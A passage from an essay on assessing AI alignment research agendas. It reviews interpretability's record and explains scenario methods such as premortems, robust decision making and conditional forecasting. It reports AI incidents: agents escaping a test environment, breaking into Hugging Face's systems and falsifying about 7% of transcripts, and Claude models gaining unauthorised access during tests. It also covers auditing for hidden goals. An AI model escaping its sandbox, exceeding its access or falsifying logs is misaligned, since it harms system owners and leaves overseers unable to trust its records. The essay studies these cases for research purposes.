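Segerie's criticism of this route has held up well so far, perhaps partly because few researchers have tried to predict specific failures. With so few attempts, the lack of success is weak evidence that such prediction is impossible. One commenter on Nanda's list had come to favour prediction over all the other routes, and wanted to use interpretability to decide between rival theories of how values form during training. Lindsey still gives anticipating how training will shape alignment as one reason for interpretability research.

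### How useful was the feedback?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and another in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Lindsey's team put considerable effort into investigating such incidents, and explaining them often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

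Looking inside a model can also show that a remedy hasn't worked. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They compared individual neurons before and after this training and found that most methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A company that only asked the model questions might have believed the knowledge was gone.

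That is the kind of feedback Nanda had hoped for, but it identifies a bad remedy without yet providing a better one. Other sources of feedback have improved too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents used public tests of behaviour to guide their search, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to larger models.

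Interpretability may therefore add little for problems that behavioural tests already measure well. It should matter most where the tests mislead, as with Sonnet 4.5. A training method could score well on deception tests by teaching the model to recognise them, and researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out.

Investigators can't always examine the model involved in an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page investigation or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had successfully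 falsified parts of roughly 7% of them.

Falsified transcripts are a good reason to have another source of evidence. But OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. In that case, the company would have benefited more from turning on a tool it already had than from better interpretability methods.

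### What changed people's minds?

The people who revised the case for interpretability usually gave reasons, so we can compare the influence of better scenarios, experimental results and changes in AI itself:

| Revision | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|
| Shah thinks better of auditing (2023) | A better scenario, which included the effect on rivals |
| Amodei sets a goal for 2027 (2025) | The pace of AI progress |
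| Google DeepMind's team gives up full reverse-engineering as its main aim (2025) | Disappointing results and more capable models |
| Anthropic's team turns to monitoring and investigations (2026) | Less readable reasoning and real incidents |

Only Shah's revision came mainly from thinking harder about the future, and it didn't redirect a research team. Segerie's arguments had been public for more than two years when Google DeepMind's team announced its change of course, and they may have had some influence, since the team credits the thoughts of many others in academia and the safety community. One critic in the comments, who had left interpretability out of a list of research problems in 2021, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But the team emphasises disappointing progress, including its own, and tools that worked poorly on the long reasoning and complicated tasks of current models.

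Those two reasons are hard to separate, because a tool that would have been good enough for the models of 2022 can be inadequate for those of 2025. Anyone writing out the steps in 2022 could have asked whether the tools would improve as fast as the models, but Nanda's list doesn't include that question.

Changes in AI also affected how much interpretability could add to other methods. Few models in 2022 wrote out long reasoning before they answered. Once many did, companies had an easy way to look for bad intentions, so interpretability added less. It is now becoming more valuable again as written reasoning becomes less informative. The list compares interpretability with having no way to see what a model is thinking, which was the wrong comparison for the few years when companies could rely on written reasoning.

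Nanda included auditing for deception in the list partly in case full understanding proved too hard, and his own team later reached roughly that conclusion. That part of the list has held up better than the hope of scientific laws.

It is less clear that ambitious research was needed to get there. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, draws on the Sonnet 4.5 case, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Researchers may have been able to find the simple method without years of trying to reverse-engineer models, or those years may have taught them where to look. Ngo, who also objected to Google DeepMind's change of course, would expect the second. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and worries that demanding a theory of change drives people away from important science. One reply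 was that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Neither side can test its view by comparison, because there is no second interpretability field that took the pragmatic approach from the start.

### What one case can't settle

Interpretability isn't a typical agenda. It grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years and attracted unusually prominent supporters and critics, which is why it is so well documented. An agenda whose theory of impact failed in its first year would have left much less to study. The three arguments considered here were also chosen from a list of 19, and a choice that included microscope AI (learning from what a model knows instead of deploying it) or international coordination might have made the list look worse.

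Hindsight also affects the choice of steps. Nanda didn't divide his arguments into steps, so someone dividing them afterwards can place the breaks exactly where the successes end and the failures begin. If "researchers find unspoken thoughts" and "researchers find concealed deception" were a single step, the auditing argument would have no well-supported step beyond the assumption that deception leaves a trace.

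Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in it. Nanda wrote the list and helped explain why his team had changed course, while Lindsey described the priorities of a team that builds the tools and chooses which successes to publish. They are more credible because they were willing to report disappointing results, but outsiders can't see how many audits found nothing useful.

The verdict on reverse-engineering could still change. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported that individual neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. In one of its tests, described by testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error measure by only 2.9%. It isn't known whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished designs. If it does, Google DeepMind's team may have been too quick to set aside its ambition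 to reverse-engineer models in 2025, and the failed prediction about sparse autoencoders may only show the limits of that one tool.

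## How can a scenario assessment be made more reliable?

Methods from military planning, project management and forecasting can guard against many of the errors described so far. The eight steps below put these methods in a workable order. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the theory of impact as a chain of steps | Standard advice for public programmes, with no comparison of the resulting decisions |
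| 2. Mark the assumptions that would sink it | Examples reported by the method's developer |
| 3. Have outsiders write several scenarios, including some where the agenda is useless or harmful | None that is direct |
| 4. Run a premortem | Several experiments, mostly about confidence |
| 5. Check that the probabilities add up to 100% | Experiments show that people break this rule |
| 6. Compare the agenda with doing nothing and with a rival | Follows from the meaning of counterfactual impact |
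| 7. Name signs and dates that would change the verdict | One small study of how to choose the signs |
| 8. Repeat with a second team and report any disagreement | None that is direct |

For a £20,000 grant, all eight would be excessive. A funder about to commit millions can afford a few weeks of this.

### Which assumptions would sink the plan?

Once the theory of impact is written down, an assessor can look for its weak points. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a RAND method that starts with a finished plan and lists its assumptions. Most are harmless, but the dangerous ones are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning that events could plausibly overturn them.

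For each dangerous assumption, the planners identify a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event that would show the assumption is failing. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for the case where it doesn't. Suppose the hidden-goal test requires reading a model's internal states, so the research group depends on AI companies for access. A leading company withdrawing access from other researchers would be a signpost. As a shaping action, the group could negotiate a written access agreement now. As a hedge, it could develop a cruder version of the test that uses only the model's answers.

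The most dangerous assumptions are often ones that nobody has written down. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed that the company should think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished. The method had worked better in 1987 on a proposed US military doctrine, which took for granted that the country would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The doctrine's writers changed it to address that assumption explicitly.

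These examples come from Dewar, who developed the method and concedes that it is difficult to measure directly how many surprises it has prevented. The manufacturer's case also shows that finding an assumption isn't enough if the organisation takes too long to act on it.

One of Dewar's techniques takes almost no effort. The planners give an outsider their list of assumptions, with a note saying that these are all the load-bearing ones they could think of. People enjoy adding something obvious that the experts missed, and Dewar reports that planners found some of the most critical assumptions this way. For the hidden-goal test, a good outsider would be someone who has managed a model release and knows how much time is left for testing in the final week.

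### Scenarios from broken assumptions

An assessor can also use the list of assumptions to create scenarios, by supposing that one load-bearing assumption has failed and working out what follows. Dewar argues that scenarios made this way are automatically relevant to the plan, unlike many that organisations commission from consultants, though they may not cover everything that matters.

For the hidden-goal test, the broken assumptions could give three scenarios: alignment turns out to be easy, companies cut off access to the models that matter, or a model fools the test and its developer trusts the result. A fourth scenario should show the test working as intended, because a set of only failures would be biased.

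People outside the agenda should write these scenarios, since the choice of scenario can reverse a ranking and the agenda's own team has reasons to prefer some futures. No experiment seems to have checked whether outsiders choose better. Outsiders also know less, and may write a scenario about a technical problem that the team has already solved. A reasonable compromise is to let the team correct factual errors but not remove a scenario. Asking the writers for "surprising" futures is also likely to produce a wider range than asking for "plausible" ones, as it did in the experiment on house prices.

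### Can software write the scenarios?

Software could produce far more scenarios than a workshop can, and could rerun them whenever the facts change. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a single language model play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations. It then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of another. A scenario counts as consistent if every factor is in the state with the most total support from the other factors.

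The same rule could apply to AI companies. Suppose fierce competition scores +2 for short safety tests and −1 for long ones, while a strict new law scores −3 for short tests and +3 for long ones. Together, they give short tests a total of −1 and long tests +2, so a scenario with fierce competition, a strict law and short tests is inconsistent. But if the assessor thinks companies will mostly ignore the law and changes its scores to −1 and +1, short tests total +1 and long tests 0, and the same scenario becomes consistent. The rule can show whether a scenario fits the panel's scores, but not whether the scores are right.

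Ross and Ross told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. They also kept a transcript of more than 250,000 words so that anyone can trace a decision, which makes the process more open than most workshops. However, all five experts were the same model, so they probably shared its blind spots, and their agreement is weak evidence. Using a different model for each expert, which Ross and Ross mention, might help somewhat. They present the German case as a proof of concept.

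Human readers can weed out poor scenarios, but not as fast as models can write them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of the risks of AI agents at work, used a model to write roughly 70 scenarios for each job role. Forty-five workers from ten roles each rated ten scenarios on qualities such as plausibility, usefulness and novelty. A second model rated the full set. It came from a different company because models tend to rate their own writing more highly. Such ratings can identify scenarios that workers find useful, but a plausibility rating isn't a probability, and fluent text may get a high rating too easily.

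*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a logic-based planner rather than a language model, partly because language models often write stories that contradict themselves. An analyst lists the actors, what each wants and every possible action. The program then finds the different endings that a limited number of events can reach, and returns one story for each.

In one test, the program started from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its stories put five of the 15 pairs at war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

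That comparison makes the program look better than it should. Anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done much better than chance, and the team built the model after the wars had happened, which may have influenced its choices even though it used older data. Abdelwahed and colleagues present the test as an illustration. The stories are also less convincing than their endings. In the one that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for help and then threatens Russia. For an alignment agenda, the sequence of events matters as much as the ending, because the agenda's work has to take effect somewhere in that sequence.

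Polyscene failed more clearly in a second test, on shipping. It missed the factory stoppages that followed attacks on ships in the Red Sea, because a stoppage required a chain of more than five events. It also couldn't represent the shipping company Maersk moving cargo across Panama by rail during a drought, because nobody had included rail transport. A version for AI would likewise never produce a scenario in which a company trains its model until it passes the hidden-goal test, unless an analyst had thought of that move and added it.

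Polyscene also gives no probabilities and treats all its scenarios as equally plausible. If a funder counts how many of 200 generated scenarios favour an agenda, the result mainly reflects how the software generates scenarios. For now, software seems most useful for suggesting cases that the human writers can accept or reject.

### Premortems

In a premortem, the people behind a plan imagine that it has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. A leader announces the failure, everyone privately writes down possible reasons, and they take turns reading them out until the list is complete. The leader then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Writing in private helps people mention problems they would normally leave out to be polite.

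The method's best-known statistic is often misquoted. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein's article describes this as a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment didn't assess how good the reasons were.

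Veinott, Klein and Wiggins later tested the method itself in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010). They had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. By Collins' account, the premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

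In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students judged a cybersecurity plan, and those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group made no significant difference.

Less confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A 2016 experiment described by Collins provides better evidence that premortems improve plans. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and suggested more effective changes. They were also better at finding serious problems that the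 planners of the real project had missed.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest set of experiments, had less encouraging results. It tested 2,345 people across four studies, on tasks such as predicting basketball results and meeting health goals. Premortems again made people less confident, but also made them blame imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck. People who did a premortem were no more likely to act to improve their results.

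An alignment team could easily do the same. Its members might write that the hidden-goal test made no difference because companies ignored it, governments were slow and a rival rushed ahead. These explanations may all be true, but they don't help to improve the test. The leader could ask for a separate list of failures that the team itself caused, for example by spending two years on small models whose hidden goals were unusually easy to find. The team would also benefit from repeating the exercise on the assumption that the project did harm.

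A funder should use the reasons for failure that a premortem produces, but not treat the team's confidence afterward as a probability. Imagining Gerald Ford winning the election made people think it more likely, and imagining failure probably has a similar effect.

### Comparing two agendas

The assessors can now assign probabilities to the scenarios. As in the formula for V, the scenarios must not overlap or leave gaps, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The total is easy to check, yet the probabilities given by Tetlock's experts added up to 158% on average. It would be sensible to ask for the probabilities before anyone reads the full stories and again afterwards. If a scenario's probability doubles after the assessors read its story, they should have to say what they learned from it.

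The next calculation compares two invented agendas that cost the same. Agenda A studies AI that resists ordinary training, so it matters most if alignment is hard. Agenda B makes modest improvements to ordinary training. The last two columns show how many percentage points each agenda would cut from the risk of catastrophe, compared with funding neither.

| How hard alignment is | Probability, first team | Probability, second team | Agenda A | Agenda B |
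|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Fairly hard | 30% | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Hard | 20% | 15% | 6 | 2 |
| Very hard | 10% | 5% | 10 | 2 |

With the first team's probabilities, agenda A is expected to reduce the risk by:

0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5 points

Agenda B's reduction is 2.0 points whatever the probabilities are, so A wins. With the second team's probabilities, A's reduction is:

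0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.7 points

Now B wins. The two teams agree completely about what each agenda would do, and their probabilities differ by no more than ten points. It is hard to imagine evidence that would settle whether the chance of easy alignment is 40% or 50%. The two researchers who worked through the Magma nearcast together disagreed by far more than ten points.

A's lead depends heavily on the least likely scenario. The first team gives the very hard case a probability of only 10%, but that case supplies 1.0 of A's 2.5 points. The two agendas would tie if A reduced the risk there by five points instead of ten, or if the first team moved five points of probability from "very hard" to "easy". Giving all four scenarios equal weight, as readers might be tempted to do when they come without probabilities, would put A far ahead with 4.25 points.

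Costs can also change the ranking. If A cost twice as much as B, it would deliver only 1.25 points for the price of B, even with the first team's probabilities.

The comparison with doing nothing is much more robust than the ranking. Both agendas reduce the expected risk under either set of probabilities, so the funder has a fairly good reason to support one of them, provided the estimated effects are roughly right. Reporting only that A ranks first would leave out the finding that both agendas are better than doing nothing.

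### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert helped develop at RAND, is a method for testing strategies without first agreeing on probabilities. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that the search for predictions can be counterproductive, and even dangerous, when the world is changing fast. Analysts use a computer to test each strategy in a very large number of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which a strategy fails, describe those conditions as scenarios, and try to adapt the strategy so that it fails less often. Decision-makers consider probabilities at the end, when they ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

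For the two agendas, the analyst would ask when A beats B. Subtracting B's effect from A's in each row of the table gives the condition:

4 × P(hard) + 8 × P(very hard) > 2 × P(easy) + 1 × P(fairly hard)

If the four probabilities keep roughly the proportions that either team gave them, A is better when the combined chance of "hard" and "very hard" is above about 23–25%. The first team puts that chance at 30% and the second at 20%. A funder can now discuss only whether alignment has at least a one-in-four chance of being hard or very hard, and can see how close the decision is.

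Which agenda is more robust depends on the measure. B has the better worst case, since it always achieves two points while A may achieve nothing. But analysts often look at regret, which is how far a choice falls short of the best available one. A's regret is at most two points, which occurs if alignment is easy, while B's reaches eight if alignment is very hard. A funder who wants a guaranteed result would pick B, and one who wants to avoid a large missed opportunity would pick A.

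People seem able to use this kind of analysis, since participants in Gong and colleagues' fishery experiment made more robust choices when they saw scenarios. But a fishery has a mathematical model that calculates how many fish remain after each decision. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) applies the approach to climate change, where researchers also have models. No comparable model calculates how a hidden-goal test affects the risk of catastrophe. A computer could run agenda A through 10,000 futures, but somebody would first have to guess its effect in each one, and readers might mistake those guesses for findings because the exercise was so large.

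### Questions with dates

The funder doesn't have to settle the disagreement immediately. Suppose it could find out how hard alignment is before choosing. It would fund B in the two easier scenarios and A in the two harder ones. With the first team's probabilities, the expected reduction would be:

0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.6 points

That is 1.1 points more than A achieves alone. With the second team's probabilities, the result is 3.0 points, 1.0 more than B achieves alone. The teams disagree about which agenda to fund, but by both estimates this knowledge adds about a point, at least twice the gap between the agendas. Nobody can know this perfectly in advance, but even a partial answer could justify a delay or a small first grant.

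To look for partial answers, the assessors can write conditional forecasting questions, which ask how an estimate would change if a particular event happened. One for the hidden-goal test might be: "By the end of 2028, will a leading AI company publish a case in which the test found a goal that nobody had planted, confirmed by another method?" Suppose an assessor gives this a 25% chance, and would think the agenda 50% likely to be useful after a yes and 10% likely after a no. The estimate today then has to be:

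0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

An assessor who had said 35% must change at least one of these numbers. Writing the numbers down in advance also makes it harder to explain away a "no" after 2028.

The answer to a good question has a real chance of changing the verdict. Here a yes has a 25% chance and would raise the estimate by 30 points, while a no would lower it by 10, so the expected change is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 points. Dramatic events are often poor signs to wait for because they are unlikely. An event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening gives an expected change of about 1.4 points.

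In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find informative questions about AI risk. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely some of these events were and how each would change their own estimate of that chance. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

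A score nine times higher can still be low. On a scale where 100% would settle the matter completely, the best of the new questions scored about 6%, and the best of the popular ones about 0.3%. The scores also depend on how eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve. The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest could be reduced by using smaller sets of questions or help from language models. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast on four of the most informative near-term events and on how each would affect the long-run risk.

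A conditional probability doesn't show what an event would cause. In the same study, the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first deprived large numbers of people of basic rights or services. A reader of a summary of the study found this surprising, because such an event might frighten governments into acting. Both effects could be real, since the event would be evidence that AI is dangerous and might also prompt a response. Similarly, companies may adopt the hidden-goal test mainly when their models have begun to behave alarmingly, so catastrophe could be more likely in futures where they use it, even if it always helps. Assessors therefore have to ask separately what would happen if the same company, with the same model, did not have the test.

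Some researchers have combined scenarios with probabilities to choose between actions. At a workshop, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute described four possible states of the world in 2030. They used estimates from forecasters and specialists to look for the policies that would most reduce AI risk. Researchers could use the same format to compare research agendas if participants also estimated what would happen without each agenda.

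### A second team

The last step is to give another team the same agenda and see whether it reaches the same verdict. The second team should write its own scenarios and estimates before it sees the first team's, or it will probably stay close to them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends a related procedure, the Delphi technique, in which experts submit forecasts remotely, often anonymously, and someone collates them. Anonymity should make it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. The paper bases its recommendation on practice in other industries and warns that none of the techniques it reviews is sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI.

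After that, the teams can exchange models. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's model and seeing what comes out, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one from nothing. If the second team puts its probabilities into the first team's table and A's score falls from 2.5 to 1.7, the teams know that they disagree about how hard alignment is. If the score hardly changes but the teams still prefer different agendas, they probably disagree about what the agendas would do, or one team thinks an important scenario is missing.

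Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise of this kind with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI. Participants in the conditional trees study were also divided. The superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harms most informative, and gave less weight than the experts to whether researchers had succeeded in aligning an advanced AI. A funder who consulted only the superforecasters would probably watch for different signs than one who consulted only the experts.

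Averaging the two teams' answers would hide their disagreement over whether A or B is better, which is what the funder most needs to know. One team prefers A by 0.5 points and the other prefers B by 0.3. The average of their probabilities is 45%, 30%, 17.5% and 7.5%, which gives A 2.1 points and puts it just ahead of B.

A more useful report would read: "Both teams would rather fund either agenda than neither. They agree on the effects, but the first team prefers A and the second prefers B. A is the better choice if there is at least a one-in-four chance that alignment is hard or very hard. We will review this at the end of 2028, or sooner if a leading company finds a hidden goal that nobody planted."
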